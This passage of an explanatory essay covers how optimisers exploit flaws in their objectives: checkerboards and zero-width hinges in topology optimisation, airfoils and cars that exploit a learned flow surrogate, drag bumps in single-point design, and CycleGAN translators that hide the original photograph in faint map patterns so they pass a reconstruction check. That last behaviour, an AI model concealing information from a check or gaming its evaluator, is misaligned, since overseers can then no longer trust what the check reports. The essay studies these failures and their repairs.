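Filters are the usual repair for both checkerboards and excessive detail. Sigmund introduced the sensitivity filter in 1994. An element's sensitivity is the rate at which the compliance changes as its density rises, and the program uses these rates to decide where to move material. The filter replaces the sensitivity of element k with

(1 / (ρₖ Σ Hᵢ)) × Σ Hᵢρᵢ(∂C/∂ρᵢ), where Hᵢ = r − distance(k, i).

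The sums cover the elements within a radius r of element k, with more weight on nearer ones. Under SIMP with p = 3, an element's own sensitivity is proportional to 3ρ², so a nearly empty square in a checkerboard has almost none, and the program tends to leave it empty. Averaging gives the square some of its solid neighbours' high sensitivity, so it starts to fill.

This filter is easy to program and adds little computing time. It changes the direction of the search, so the program no longer follows the true gradient of its stated objective, but it doesn't correct the simulation or the list of allowed designs. Sigmund and Petersson found that the filter worked well in practice, but they had no proof that the filtered problem had a solution. They wrote that an engineer who relies on such rules of thumb "simply produces pictures that people want to see" without knowing which problem the program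 has solved.

The density filter puts the averaging into the problem itself. The simulation receives, for each element e, the weighted average

ρ̃ₑ = Σ Hₑᵢρᵢ / Σ Hₑᵢ,

with the same kind of weights. Take a radius of 1.5 element widths. The element itself has a weight of 1.5, its four neighbours across an edge have 0.5 each, and its four diagonal neighbours, at a distance of √2, have about 0.086 each. The weights add up to 3.843.

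In a checkerboard, a solid element has four empty neighbours across its edges and four solid ones on the diagonals. Its filtered density is (1.5 + 0.343)/3.843, or 0.48. An empty element has solid neighbours only across its four edges, so its filtered density is 2/3.843, or 0.52. The pattern almost vanishes, as the following figures for p = 3 show.

| Element | Density before | Density after | Share of solid stiffness |
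|---|---|---|---|
| Solid, in a checkerboard | 1 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Empty, in a checkerboard | 0 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Solid, deep inside a thick bar | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Solid, beside a straight edge | 1 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Empty, beside a straight edge | 0 | 0.17 | 0.005 |

With the filter, the simulation treats the checkerboard as nearly uniform material with about one eighth of the solid stiffness, so the pattern loses its fourfold advantage. The four-node elements are just as inaccurate as before, but the filter keeps strong checkerboards from reaching them.

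Bourdin proved that the filtered problem has at least one solution and that designs on finer grids converge towards a solution if the filter stays fixed. The raw densities converge weakly, which means that their averages over areas converge. A checkerboard with ever smaller squares converges in this sense to uniform grey, so the raw densities may still oscillate. An engineer should therefore build from the filtered densities, which the simulation evaluated.

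The filter radius must also be a fixed physical length. *Checkerboard Problem to Topology Optimization of Continuum Structures* (2013) kept it at 1.5 elements while refining the grid, so the filter covered a shrinking area and the design still changed. *PyHexTop* set the radius to 4 percent of the beam's length and obtained the same layout on grids of 60 by 20, 120 by 40 and 300 by 100.

Filtering makes the structure somewhat less stiff. When Bourdin increased the radius from 0.015 to 0.05 on the 150 by 50 grid, the compliance rose from 232.52 to 281.65, or 21 percent. Rahmatalla and Swan objected that each filter strength has its own optimal design, so the engineer's choice of radius strongly affects the result. Filtering can also erase useful detail. Their unfiltered design for a bridge with a 1,000-metre span included fine members that suggested cables above the deck and compression members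 below it. They argued that a filter or a perimeter limit might have removed these members.

This objection is fair, but the radius represents a real requirement that the original problem left out. The engineer can set it according to the thinnest bar a workshop can make. A radius chosen only because the resulting picture looks tidy is harder to justify.

The density filter also leaves grey edges, as the table shows. Lazarov, Wang and Sigmund (2016), in *Length scale and manufacturability in density-based topology optimization*, measured this in an L-shaped bracket with an index that runs from 0 percent for a design with only solid and empty areas to 100 percent for uniform half density. With the filter alone, the index was about 20 percent and the compliance was 201.50. They then added a projection, which pushes filtered densities above a threshold towards 1 and those below it towards 0.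 The index fell below 1 percent, and the compliance fell to 149.51, partly because the soft grey edges were gone. But projection can bring back small features that the filter had suppressed. *On projection methods, convergence and robust formulations in topology optimization* (2011) shows that simple projection does not ensure that local details stop changing as the grid becomes finer.

### Hinges with no width

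Small features cause the most trouble in compliant mechanisms, which are one-piece devices that move by bending, such as a plastic gripper that closes its jaws when someone squeezes the handle. Topology optimisation often produces grippers in which two stiff parts meet at a single node. In the simulation, the parts can rotate freely about that node while it transmits force between them, like a pin that takes up no space and never breaks.

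The four-node element again makes a point contact look better than it is, but here the objective also favours the result. Yin and Ananthasuresh (2003), in *Design of Distributed Compliant Mechanisms*, note that the usual formulations favour flexibility for the desired movement and stiffness against the applied loads. The optimum is a set of rigid bars with pin joints. A more accurate simulation would rule out a hinge of zero width, but the objective would still favour the thinnest hinge the grid allowed.

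Engineers can replace each hinge by hand after the optimisation. Lammering gives formulas for several common shapes of real flexure hinge, so designers can choose one that bends far enough and carries the internal loads without failing. A workshop can make the resulting design, but the search did not account for the new hinge, and Lazarov and colleagues warn that such changes can make a design no longer optimal. Researchers have continued to look for ways to prevent the hinges during the search. *Thermodynamic Topology Optimization of compliant mechanisms*, for example, combines several objectives.

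### Scoring thinned and thickened versions

Robust formulations test whether a design would survive small manufacturing errors. The program projects one set of filtered densities at three different thresholds. A high threshold keeps only the densest parts and gives a thinned version, a low threshold gives a thickened one, and a middle threshold gives the blueprint. In *Note on the minimum length scale and its defining parameters*, Trillet, Duysinx and Fernández (2021) use the worst score among the three as the objective and apply the material limit to the thickened version.

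A single-point hinge disappears when the structure becomes thinner. The gripper then falls into separate parts and scores badly, so the search has to widen the hinge. Narrow gaps, by contrast, close when the structure becomes thicker.

Trillet and colleagues give formulas that link the thresholds to a minimum width. Averaging across a long straight bar exactly as wide as the filter radius gives a density of 0.75 at its centre and 0.5 at its edges. If the thresholds are 0.75 for the thinned version and 0.5 for the blueprint, the blueprint keeps the bar at its full width, while the thinned version reduces it to a line. Any narrower bar would vanish from the thinned version, so a bar that has to carry load in all three versions must be at least as wide as the filter radius.

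This repair adds tolerance of manufacturing error to the evaluator's requirements, and the restriction on width follows from that. The guarantee holds only if the three versions have the same arrangement of bars and holes, and Lazarov and colleagues cite mechanisms and optical devices in which the arrangements differed. The edges of the region also need special treatment because the filter's averaging area is cut off there.

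In the grippers designed by Lazarov and colleagues, robustness lowered the score for jaw movement from 1.02 for an ordinary projected design to 0.91 for the blueprint of the robust design. The robust gripper's thinned and thickened versions both scored 0.85, so it would still work if the manufacturer made it slightly too thin or too thick.

The larger drawback is computing time, because each version normally needs its own simulation. In 2016 Lazarov and colleagues considered this, together with the large number of iterations, the main reason industry had not adopted the method. They also described a shortcut for the stiffness problem, which is to simulate only the thinned version. That version is always the least stiff because it never has more material than the others at any point.

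The shortcut also makes SIMP's penalty unnecessary. Grey material at the edges counts toward the material limit in the thickened version but adds little or no stiffness in the thinned one, so it is inefficient even without the cubic penalty. For the L-shaped bracket, the robust blueprint had a compliance of 151.00 with p = 3 and 148.28 with p = 1, about the same as the 149.51 of the ordinary projected design.

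### Stiffness and strength

A structure can be free of checkerboards, stray detail and point hinges and still be unfit for use. The objective, compliance, measures only stiffness, but whether a part breaks depends on its peak stress. Mirzendehdel and Suresh compare several methods on an L-shaped bracket loaded halfway up its end face. One method, which repeatedly deletes the least useful elements, gave a compliance of 21.2 and a peak stress of 490 megapascals. Another gave a compliance of 19.2 and a peak stress of 19.6 megapascals. An engineer who compared only the compliances would see a difference of about 10 percent and miss the 25-fold difference in peak stress.

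Some missing requirements can be added with little loss of stiffness. For a gripper with enough material to fill 65 percent of its design region, Mirzendehdel and Suresh required the program to keep the material around the circular cutouts where the device is clamped. The compliance, as a fraction of its starting value, rose only from 0.32 to 0.33. The simulation was already accurate, but it did not include information about which surfaces the gripper needed to fit the rest of the machine.

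## Wings and cars shaped against a learned flow model

Engineers use optimisation to shape wings and car bodies, often replacing a slow airflow simulation with a learned model (a surrogate). The search may then find shapes that the surrogate scores far too highly, a failure called surrogate exploitation.

Air flowing past a wing pushes on it. Lift is the part of this force at right angles to the oncoming air, and drag is the part along it. Engineers write them as

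L = ½ρV²S·C_L and D = ½ρV²S·C_D,

where ρ is the density of the air, V its speed relative to the wing and S the wing's area. The coefficients C_L and C_D describe the effect of the wing's shape and of its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air. Dividing one by the other gives the lift-to-drag ratio, a common measure of efficiency. In still air, a glider with a ratio of 40 travels 40 metres forward for every metre it sinks. An airfoil, the cross-section of a wing, can have a ratio in the hundreds, because the calculation leaves out wingtips, tail and fuselage.

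A full flow simulation divides the surrounding air into cells, often millions of them, and solves for the pressure and velocity in each. *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 103 aerodynamic design tasks, reports that simulating one car takes about 90 hours on a single processor core. At that rate, a search through 10,000 cars would take one core about a century. The learned surrogate for the same task needs about a minute per car.

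### A surrogate for airfoils

XFoil, a simulator for airfoils, treats most of the air as frictionless and calculates friction only in the thin layer next to the surface. It needs roughly a thousandth as much computation as a fuller simulation. But it sometimes fails to converge, and its results have sharp kinks as the shape changes, which can stop a gradient method too early.

In *NeuralFoil*, Sharpe and Hansman (2025) describe a neural network that imitates XFoil without these drawbacks. They generated about 7.9 million combinations of airfoil and flow conditions by blending and altering known airfoils, and ran XFoil on each. The network takes 18 numbers describing the shape, plus the flow conditions, and returns lift, drag and other quantities. On test cases generated in the same way, the largest version differed from XFoil by an average of 2.0 percent in drag. It analysed 100,000 cases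 on a laptop in 12 seconds, while XFoil took 42 minutes.

XFoil converged in only 56 percent of the generated cases. Sharpe and Hansman used the failures as well, by training the network to predict whether XFoil would converge. NeuralFoil turns this prediction into a confidence score between 0 and 1:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(z − d²)).

Here z is the network's raw estimate, and d is the case's distance from the centre of the training data, measured relative to the data's spread. If z is 28, for example, a case with d² = 25 has a confidence of 0.95, and one with d² = 35 has a confidence below 0.001. Far from the training data, d² grows faster than z can, so the confidence falls towards zero. Without the d² term, the network might give high confidence to a shape unlike anything in its training data.

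The score is useful, but it predicts whether XFoil would produce an answer, not whether NeuralFoil's drag figure is right.

### Airfoils with a predicted ratio of 700

In one task, Fazliani and colleagues set out to find the airfoil with the highest lift-to-drag ratio at an angle of attack of 5 degrees, using NeuralFoil as the evaluator. With no constraints, the search produces thin, highly cambered (strongly curved) airfoils with predicted ratios of 400 to 700. Fazliani and colleagues call these shapes aerodynamically meaningless. As the airfoil becomes thinner and more curved, the predicted ratio keeps rising while NeuralFoil's confidence falls towards zero, so a search that optimizes only the ratio moves into the region where NeuralFoil is least reliable.

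They therefore added constraints. The airfoil must be at least 12.8 percent as thick as it is long at a point a third of the way back, to leave room for the wing's main beam. Other constraints limit the waviness of the surface and the wing's tendency to pitch nose-down, and the confidence must exceed 0.90. Rejecting every design that broke a rule would have given the search no indication of which way to move, so they subtracted penalties from the score:

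score = C_L/C_D − 500 × Σvₖ.

Each vₖ is the fraction by which the design misses constraint k, with 1 for a complete failure. An airfoil with a predicted ratio of 700 that completely fails one constraint scores 200, below a valid airfoil with a ratio of 360. A slight violation lowers the score only slightly, which helps gradient methods return to valid designs. However, missing one constraint by 2 percent lowers the score by just 10 points, so it would raise the total score if it increased the ratio by more than 10. The final design therefore still needs checking against the constraints themselves.

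Four search methods produced airfoils with predicted ratios between 255 and 364. A gradient method then refined the best design from each, and all four ended up with nearly identical shapes and predicted ratios of about 360. When Fazliani and colleagues evaluated these shapes with XFoil, the ratio fell to about 327, a gap of roughly 9 percent. For some other designs, the gap reached about 18 percent.

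This is partly because the score divides lift by drag, and the drag is very small. An airfoil with a lift coefficient of 1.5 and a ratio of 327 has a drag coefficient of about 0.0046. If a surrogate underestimates that drag coefficient by 0.001, the ratio rises to about 418. The best designs also lay near the limit of the confidence constraint, where NeuralFoil's predictions are poorest. Requiring a confidence above 0.90 removed the absurd airfoils but left a noticeable error in the best ones.

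NeuralFoil's estimates of the pitching force were also slightly off, so a design that just met the limit in NeuralFoil could break it in XFoil. Fazliani and colleagues allowed for this by using a stricter limit during refinement. XFoil is also an approximation, and because NeuralFoil was trained on its results, comparing the two can't reveal errors they share.

### A stubby aircraft and a drooping car

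Blocking one region of bad designs can send the search to another. In a task on blended-wing aircraft, whose body and wings form one continuous shape, the original objective was average skin friction, which omits the drag caused by air pressure. Fazliani and colleagues also tried total drag, as predicted by a surrogate called BlendedNet. With that objective, every search method converged on a stubby aircraft about as wide as it was long, with a predicted drag coefficient of 0.003 to 0.004, compared with 0.027 for a reference design.

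A textbook formula shows that the predicted drag is too low to be right. Any wing of finite width that produces lift also produces a minimum amount of drag, called induced drag. Its coefficient is about C_L²/(πA), where C_L is the lift coefficient and A is the aspect ratio, the square of the wingspan divided by the wing area. The required lift coefficient averaged 0.206 and the stubby aircraft's aspect ratio was 1.02, which gives an induced drag coefficient of about 0.013. The predicted total drag coefficient was less than a third of that.

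Fazliani and colleagues then required an aspect ratio of at least 2.5. The predicted drag roughly doubled, to between 0.006 and 0.007. For the new design, the formula gives 0.0054 for induced drag, which leaves only about 0.001 for friction and all other drag. The design pushed a different set of dimensions to their limits, and Fazliani and colleagues concluded that the constraint had shifted the exploit without removing it.

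The car task shows a similar failure. A design consists of 20 adjustments to a standard estate car, and the objective is to minimise the drag coefficient. The surrogate's average error on ordinary cars from its dataset was about 2.4 percent. Four search methods found nearly the same car, with a drag coefficient of about 0.065. Production cars typically have values between 0.2 and 0.35. The optimised car's rear drooped until it had almost no ground clearance, and 13 of the 20 adjustments were at their limits.

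ShapeBench includes a diagnostic suite to catch such designs. It first runs fixed checks for rule violations, extreme geometry and implausible aerodynamic figures. A language model then writes a report based on the results and pictures of the design. One of the drooping cars passed all six rule checks and all four aerodynamic checks. Its drag coefficient passed because the check accepted anything from 0 to 1.5. All three geometry checks raised warnings, one of them because 80 percent of the adjustments were at or near their limits. The language model identified the collapsed rear from the pictures, rated the risk of surrogate exploitation as high, and recommended a constraint on ground clearance.

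Nobody has confirmed this diagnosis with a full simulation, because the dataset's creators ran their 12,000 simulations under a restricted licence and released only the results. Settings at their limits are weak evidence alone, since a good design can also lie at a limit. But here, narrowing the limits pushed even more settings to the edge, which suggests the surrogate had no sensible optimum in the middle of the range.

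Some of the low drag comes from the objective, and would appear even if a perfect flow simulation replaced the surrogate. The calculation divides the drag force by a fixed area of 2.37 square metres, but the search can shrink the whole car to 80 percent of its original size in each dimension. That reduces the frontal area to 64 percent, so a car of unchanged shape would appear to have a 36 percent lower drag coefficient. Correcting for this raises the drooping car's coefficient from 0.065 to about 0.10, which is still about half that of the most streamlined production cars.

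### Switching off the confidence constraint

In *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a confidence constraint matters by running a search with and without one. They optimised a small glider's wing section and elevator movements together, using NeuralFoil to predict the lift, drag and pitching force. For the comparison, the glider had to land softly in the shortest possible distance, and a lower score was better.

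The constraint requires a confidence of at least 0.6, but only near the angles of attack and airspeeds that the glider meets on its flight path. Requiring it everywhere would reject good wings because of conditions they never encounter. The program updates these conditions after every change to the design, because each new wing flies differently and a list chosen in advance might miss some that matter. The updates take almost no extra computation.

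Without the constraint, the predicted cost was 160, 17 percent lower than the 192 with it. The confidence fell almost to zero. The wing section was a third as thick as it was long, and its upper surface crossed below the lower one. XFoil failed to converge at 92 percent of the operating points near the flight path. At the remaining points, NeuralFoil's median error was 13 percent. With the constraint, the confidence stayed at 0.97 and the median error was 3.5 percent.

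The 13 percent figure probably understates the problem, because it covers only the few points where XFoil produced a result. The crossed surfaces are clearer evidence of failure, since nobody could build that wing. Sharpe and Hansman note that both XFoil and NeuralFoil will analyse airfoils whose surfaces cross, and they recommend requiring a positive thickness everywhere. That rule excludes the impossible shape, but it would not exclude a buildable airfoil whose performance NeuralFoil predicts wrongly.

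A confidence constraint might also exclude good designs because they are unusual. But in a separate task, Affinita and colleagues maximised the glider's range with the constraint on, and the average distance, as rescored with XFoil, still rose from 24 to 60 metres.

### A problem on which the surrogate held up

Sharpe and Hansman had looked for surrogate exploitation and found none. They tested NeuralFoil on a problem from Drela's *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization* (1998), designing an airfoil for the wing of the Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft. The task is to minimise the weighted average drag at six lift coefficients between 0.8 and 1.6, with constraints on thickness, pitching force and the angles of the front and rear edges. Drela had designed the aircraft's real airfoil by hand, so they could compare NeuralFoil's result with an expert's.

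They optimised one airfoil with NeuralFoil and another with XFoil, then analysed both with XFoil. The two had similar shapes and similar drag, and both resembled Drela's. If the first optimisation had exploited errors specific to NeuralFoil, its airfoil should have done clearly worse in the XFoil analysis.

ShapeBench includes nearly the same problem, and its results agree. NeuralFoil and XFoil differed on the best design by no more than 0.5 percent for four of the five search methods and by 2.67 percent for the fifth. NeuralFoil was very accurate on this problem, but its prediction was about 9 percent too high in the search for the highest ratio, although Fazliani and colleagues applied much the same constraints to both.

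The difference probably comes from what each problem rewards. If a NeuralFoil error makes an airfoil look better at one lift coefficient, it affects only one of the six points in the average, and the airfoil still has to do well at the other five. The Daedalus problem also minimises drag at fixed values of lift, so the search gains nothing from an overestimate of lift at a given angle. Its best airfoils are thinner and less curved than those with the highest ratios, for which NeuralFoil is known to be biased.

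Sharpe and Hansman's experiment shows that a surrogate can be safe on a realistic, well-constrained problem. The later airfoils with predicted ratios of 400 to 700 showed that their conclusion that NeuralFoil is not prone to exploitation was too broad.

Even on the Daedalus problem, the computed airfoils were flawed because their lower surfaces were slightly hollow near the front, where Drela's was flatter. The aircraft's wing was covered in thin plastic shrunk onto a frame, and the plastic would have lifted away over a hollow and formed a bubble. The XFoil-optimised airfoil had the same hollow, so the cause was a requirement missing from the specification.

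### One bump for each flight condition

Drela's chapter mainly describes a failure that occurs without a learned model. He started from his own Daedalus airfoil and used a conventional flow simulation to minimise its drag at a single lift coefficient, 1.25. Without geometric constraints, the airfoil soon became impossibly thin. After several attempts he found a workable set of constraints, and the search then reduced the drag by 13 percent.

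The new airfoil improved on the old one only very close to a lift coefficient of 1.25 and was worse elsewhere. Giving the search more freedom over the shape narrowed the useful range further.

The cause was a small bump on the surface. On a slow-flying wing, the smooth layer of air next to the surface can separate from it, become turbulent and reattach further back. This leaves a pocket of stagnant air called a separation bubble, and the mixing as the air reattaches adds drag. The optimised bump filled the space where the bubble would have been. But the bubble moves as the lift changes. At lower lift, the air separated from the bump itself and formed a larger bubble. At higher lift, the flow turned turbulent too far forward, which increased friction and quickly led to a stall.

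Drela blamed the problem he had set, since the search had solved it correctly. The bump reduced drag at the specified lift, according to a simulation he had no reason to distrust. But an aircraft has to fly at more than one lift coefficient, and the objective left that out.

Multi-point optimisation is the usual repair. Instead of the drag at one condition, the program minimises a weighted sum over several:

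F = w₁C_D(condition 1) + w₂C_D(condition 2) + … + wᵣC_D(condition r).

Drela first used two lift coefficients, 1.0 and 1.5, and got an airfoil with two bumps. With six he got six bumps, although the drag between the sampled conditions was much more even. He wrote that even the most experienced aerodynamicist could not have foreseen this "rather silly" solution. It was easy to see afterwards, both in the airfoil's outline and in a plot of drag against lift, which dipped at the sampled values.

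Something similar happens near the speed of sound, where shock waves on the wing cause much of the drag. Drela optimised a well-known airfoil at Mach 0.74, or 74 percent of the speed of sound. This removed the shock wave and cut drag by 37 percent, but drag rose considerably at lower speeds. Optimising for two speeds produced two bumps, one for the shock at each speed. Poole, Allen and Rendall (2018) likewise warn in *Comparison of Point Design and Range-Based Objectives for Transonic Aerofoil Optimization* that minimising drag at one fixed condition can produce shock-free airfoils that perform poorly at others.

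### How many conditions are enough

Drela suspected that the number of sampled conditions has to grow with the number of free shape variables. Li, Huyse and Padula (2001) proved a version of this in *Robust Airfoil Optimization to Achieve Consistent Drag Reduction Over a Mach Range*. If an airfoil has m free shape variables, the designer needs at least m + 1 conditions to avoid tailoring the shape to the sampled ones.

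The proof compares how a small change of shape affects drag at sampled and unsampled speeds. For each of the r sampled speeds, the gradient is a list of m numbers giving the effect of each shape variable on drag. At the optimum, the weighted gradients add up to zero, so any one of them can be calculated from the other r − 1. If r is no greater than m, these gradients cannot cover every direction of change. In at least one remaining direction, a small step of size t changes drag at the sampled speeds only in proportion to t². At some other speed, the same step can reduce drag in proportion to t. If t is 0.01, t² is 0.0001, so the designer could noticeably reduce drag at that speed with almost no change at the sampled speeds. The optimiser missed this improvement because its objective includes drag only at the sampled speeds.

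Failing the test shows that an airfoil can be improved but not by how much, so the airfoil may still be good. Sharpe and Hansman used 18 shape variables and only six conditions, far fewer than the 19 the rule would require without other constraints, and their airfoil still resembled the expert's. Drela needed 90 variables to approach the optimum in his six-point problem. Each of NeuralFoil's 18 variables changes a broad stretch of the surface, which makes a narrow bump hard to form. Restricting the shape is a simple remedy, but Li and colleagues point out that a very restricted search only selects from shapes somebody has already thought of.

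Adding conditions also takes more computation, since each one normally needs its own flow simulation for every candidate. Li and colleagues proposed a method that adjusts the weights as the search proceeds and chooses changes that reduce drag consistently across the range of speeds, so that the airfoil doesn't improve at one speed by getting worse at others. A fast surrogate also makes it practical to include more conditions. NeuralFoil can analyse an airfoil at a hundred lift coefficients in under a second. A designer can then run XFoil on the finished airfoil at values between those the search used, which would reveal the surrogate's errors and any bumps suited to particular conditions.

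## Image translators that hide the original picture in the output

CycleGAN, a system that turns one type of picture into another, is evaluated partly by a network that is still learning. Training adjusts this network and the one it checks to improve the same score, whereas a surrogate for airflow stays fixed during a search for its errors. One CycleGAN network ended up hiding a whole photograph in a street map, in a pattern too faint for people to see, and the other used the pattern to recover the photograph.

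### There and back again

A program that turns aerial photographs into maps can learn from matched pairs, each a photograph and a map of the same place. Matched pairs are often expensive, and for some tasks, such as turning horses into zebras, they don't exist. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which learns from two unmatched collections of images instead.

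CycleGAN trains four networks together. One translator, G, turns a photograph x into a map G(x), and another, F, turns a map y into a photograph F(y). The other two are discriminators, one for maps and one for photographs, which learn to tell real pictures from generated ones. A translator's score improves when its discriminator makes mistakes.

An output can look realistic without matching the input. G could turn a photograph of a harbour into a convincing map of a golf course, and the discriminator would classify the map as real because it doesn't receive the photograph. When Zhu and colleagues trained on street scenes with the discriminators as the only training signal, they got mode collapse, with the same output for every photograph.

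They therefore added a cycle-consistency loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

L_cyc = E[‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁] + E[‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁].

E is the average over the training pictures, and the double bars add up the absolute differences between two pictures' colour values. The first term measures how much a photograph changes when it is translated into a map and back. The second measures the same for a map translated into a photograph and back. The full objective adds this loss, multiplied by 10, to the two realism scores.

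Zhu and colleagues compared this to translating a sentence from English into French and back, which should return the original sentence. They hoped the loss would rule out arbitrary pairings, so that a photograph of a harbour would become a map of that harbour. On the street scenes, where the task was to colour each object by category, adding the loss raised a measure of overlap with the correct answer from 0.07 to 0.16.

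The cycle-consistency loss only measures whether a translation can be reversed, and many wrong translations can be. For example, CycleGAN sometimes swapped the colours for trees and buildings. If the other translator swaps them back, the loss does not penalize the mistake.

### Dots on a grey roof

A map leaves out details such as roof colours and the positions of trees. Many different photographs therefore correspond to the same map, and nobody could rebuild the right one from an ordinary map. Zhu and colleagues noticed that the rebuilt photographs were still often close to the originals, but they did not explain why.

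Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* that CycleGAN hides information about the original picture in its output. (Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent.) They trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, going through the data 500 times, and then tested it on a photograph it had never processed, which showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey on the generated map, yet the dots reappeared in the photograph rebuilt from that map. Something similar happened with nearly every photograph they tried.

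F received only the map, so the dots had to be in the map somehow. When Chu and colleagues boosted the local contrast, a fine texture appeared in areas that had looked blank. A real map treated the same way did not show this texture.

They then added random noise to the generated maps and measured how much the rebuilt photographs changed, averaging over 50 photographs. Noise of only about 3 out of 256 colour levels, too little for anyone to notice, changed the rebuilt photographs almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across neighbouring pixels had little effect. So most of the information about the photograph was in tiny differences between nearby pixels, not in the roads and parks that a person would read.

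In another test, Chu and colleagues edited a tree into a grassy field in two copies of a photograph, at a different place in each. They recorded how each tree changed the generated map and added both changes to the original map. The photograph rebuilt from that map contained both trees. But adding the same change to the map of an entirely different place did not reliably produce a tree, so the code depended on the rest of the picture.

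### How much fits in a map

A 256 by 256 pixel picture with three colour values per pixel has 196,608 values. If each value can drop by one level, stay the same or rise by one, it can carry log₂3 bits, or about 1.58. The whole picture can then carry about 312,000 bits, or 39 kilobytes, which is usually more than a decent JPEG of a photograph that size takes up.

This is an upper limit, and a trained network is unlikely to use the space so efficiently. It doesn't have to, because changes of two or three levels are also invisible, and small errors in the rebuilt photograph add little to the loss.

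The map discriminator could in principle learn to spot the pattern. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, suggest that this is too hard because the discriminator never gets a real map and a generated map of the same place to compare.

Chu and colleagues adjusted the colour values of arbitrary maps by gradient descent until F, the network that turns maps into photographs, produced a photograph of their choice. The altered maps looked the same as before. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples, and many neural networks are vulnerable to them. In CycleGAN, this vulnerability lowers the loss, so training makes F more vulnerable. The longer the networks had trained, the smaller the alteration needed. Dharna and colleagues describe the case as collusion between the two translators.

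### What the hidden copy conceals

An invisible pattern in a map can matter even to someone who only wants the map, because it lets the model pass the reconstruction check when the visible part is wrong. Bashkirova and colleagues translated frames from a driving game into pictures with one colour per category of object. In one frame, CycleGAN coloured a car partly as a building and partly as a tree, yet rebuilt the car perfectly.

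Researchers found hidden signals in all three translation systems they tested. In one experiment, the systems translated one animated figure into another performing the same actions. A good translation would have lost almost no information, but the hidden signal still appeared. The difference in information between photographs and maps therefore can't be the whole cause. Perhaps a faint copy is easier to learn than a correct translation.

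To measure the effect, Bashkirova and colleagues replaced every colour in a generated map with the nearest colour from the standard map palette. This removes faint variations and leaves the visible map nearly unchanged. They then rebuilt the photograph from the recoloured map. For ordinary CycleGAN on the maps data, the reconstruction error grew by 21.8.

Their simplest repair added random noise to the map during training, before F received it, so that a faint message would not survive. This reduced the growth in error to 12.3. A second repair used an extra discriminator to compare the original photograph with the rebuilt one, and reduced the growth to 7.5. But that version also gave the cycle loss a weight of 1 or 2 instead of 10, so some of the improvement may come from penalizing reconstruction errors less.

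Neither repair made the maps much more accurate. The accuracy score rose from 0.233 to about 0.24, while a system trained on matched pairs reached 0.301. Suppressing the hidden signal gave the networks no information about what a correct map looks like. Adding noise during training helped more with the animated figures, reducing the translation error by about a third.

### Wrinkles that vanish and return

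The same problem affects programs that edit faces. In *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing*, Gao, Wei and colleagues (2021) used an existing editor, StarGAN, to add glasses to a portrait. The edit also removed the person's wrinkles and moles. When they used StarGAN to remove the glasses from the edited image, almost all the wrinkles and moles came back.

The hidden copy also interfered with later edits. When Gao and colleagues requested a different change to an edited portrait, the program tended to return the original face instead.

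They first tried data augmentation, which means altering the edited picture at random before translating it back. Horizontal flips, changes of colour and contrast, rotations, shifts and rescaling did not stop the generator from hiding the original picture, presumably because they move or recolour the hidden pattern along with the face and leave it readable. Random noise helped somewhat, but the faces still lacked fine detail. As with the maps, the generator did not learn to draw the missing detail when the hidden pattern was damaged.

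Another option is to require the program to return a portrait unchanged when nobody has requested an edit. Gao and colleagues report that this requirement is too strict, because the program then tends to leave faces unchanged even when it should edit them.

Their own method removes the reason for hiding detail in the output. It separates the fine detail from the input portrait and feeds it directly into the last stages of the generator, and a second discriminator checks only the fine detail of the result. They ran each portrait through the program twice with no edit requested and measured the difference between the two outputs. The difference is large when detail vanishes and then returns. The four augmented versions scored between 0.059 and 0.122, and the new method scored 0.021. Feeding detail in directly suits faces, because an edited portrait should keep its wrinkles, but it would not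 suit maps, which should not show the dots on a roof.

### Filtering out the fine pattern

Training a program to find cell nuclei in microscope images normally requires people to outline thousands of nuclei by hand. In *Focus on Content not Noise*, Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this by drawing random ellipses as outlines and having CycleGAN turn them into realistic microscope images. In one severe failure, the generated image showed a single nucleus, but CycleGAN used that image to rebuild the whole original drawing, which had many nuclei. A program trained on such pairs would learn to mark nuclei where none are visible.

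Utz and colleagues put a filter between the two translators. It uses the discrete cosine transform, the method behind JPEG, to express an image as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, then removes the finest half. Only the cycle loss uses the filtered image. The discriminators still score the unfiltered one, so the generator must still produce realistic texture.

They then trained a nucleus-finding program entirely on generated images and tested it on real ones. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed nuclei and false detections, rose from 68.6 to 74.0 percent. With a stricter requirement for matching the true outline, the score rose from 43.3 to 67.4 percent. Most of the first gain came from fewer false detections, and the share of real nuclei found fell slightly, from 63.7 to 61.1 percent.

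A neural network that removes noise did about as well as the filter on the looser test (74.7) but worse on the stricter one (62.4). Adding random noise, which had helped with the maps, made training unstable, and the average score on the looser test dropped to 50.3.

Even with the filter, the generated images sometimes lacked nuclei from the original drawing. But the rebuilt drawing now left out the same nuclei, so it matched the image. Utz and colleagues therefore used the rebuilt drawings as the training labels. This works because any correctly labelled image will do for training. Someone who needed a translation of one particular drawing could still get an image with nuclei missing.

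### Current image translation

According to *An Example for Domain Adaptation Using CycleGAN* (2026), CycleGAN remains the most common choice for adapting images from one domain to another without matched pairs, although the newer contrastive unpaired translation often adds fewer false details. The newer method compares patches of the output with the corresponding patches of the input. It does not translate the output back into the original, so a hidden copy would serve no purpose.

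*DSA-CycleGAN* (Nisar, Feuerhake and Lampert, 2026) studies hidden signals in images of kidney tissue. Laboratories colour tissue with different stains, and a program trained on one stain often fails on another. CycleGAN can translate the other stains into the one used in training, but the translated images contain invisible noise that interferes with the program. The noise is worst for the stains CD68 and CD34, which mark features that are hard to infer from the training stain.

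Nisar and colleagues compared several repairs. One, which Chu and colleagues proposed in 2017, gives the translated image an extra channel, besides the three colours, to carry the information needed to translate it back. Nisar and colleagues' own repair adds a loss that compares how a trained network responds to translated and real images. The table gives the average F1 score for finding glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units, measured against specialists' markings.

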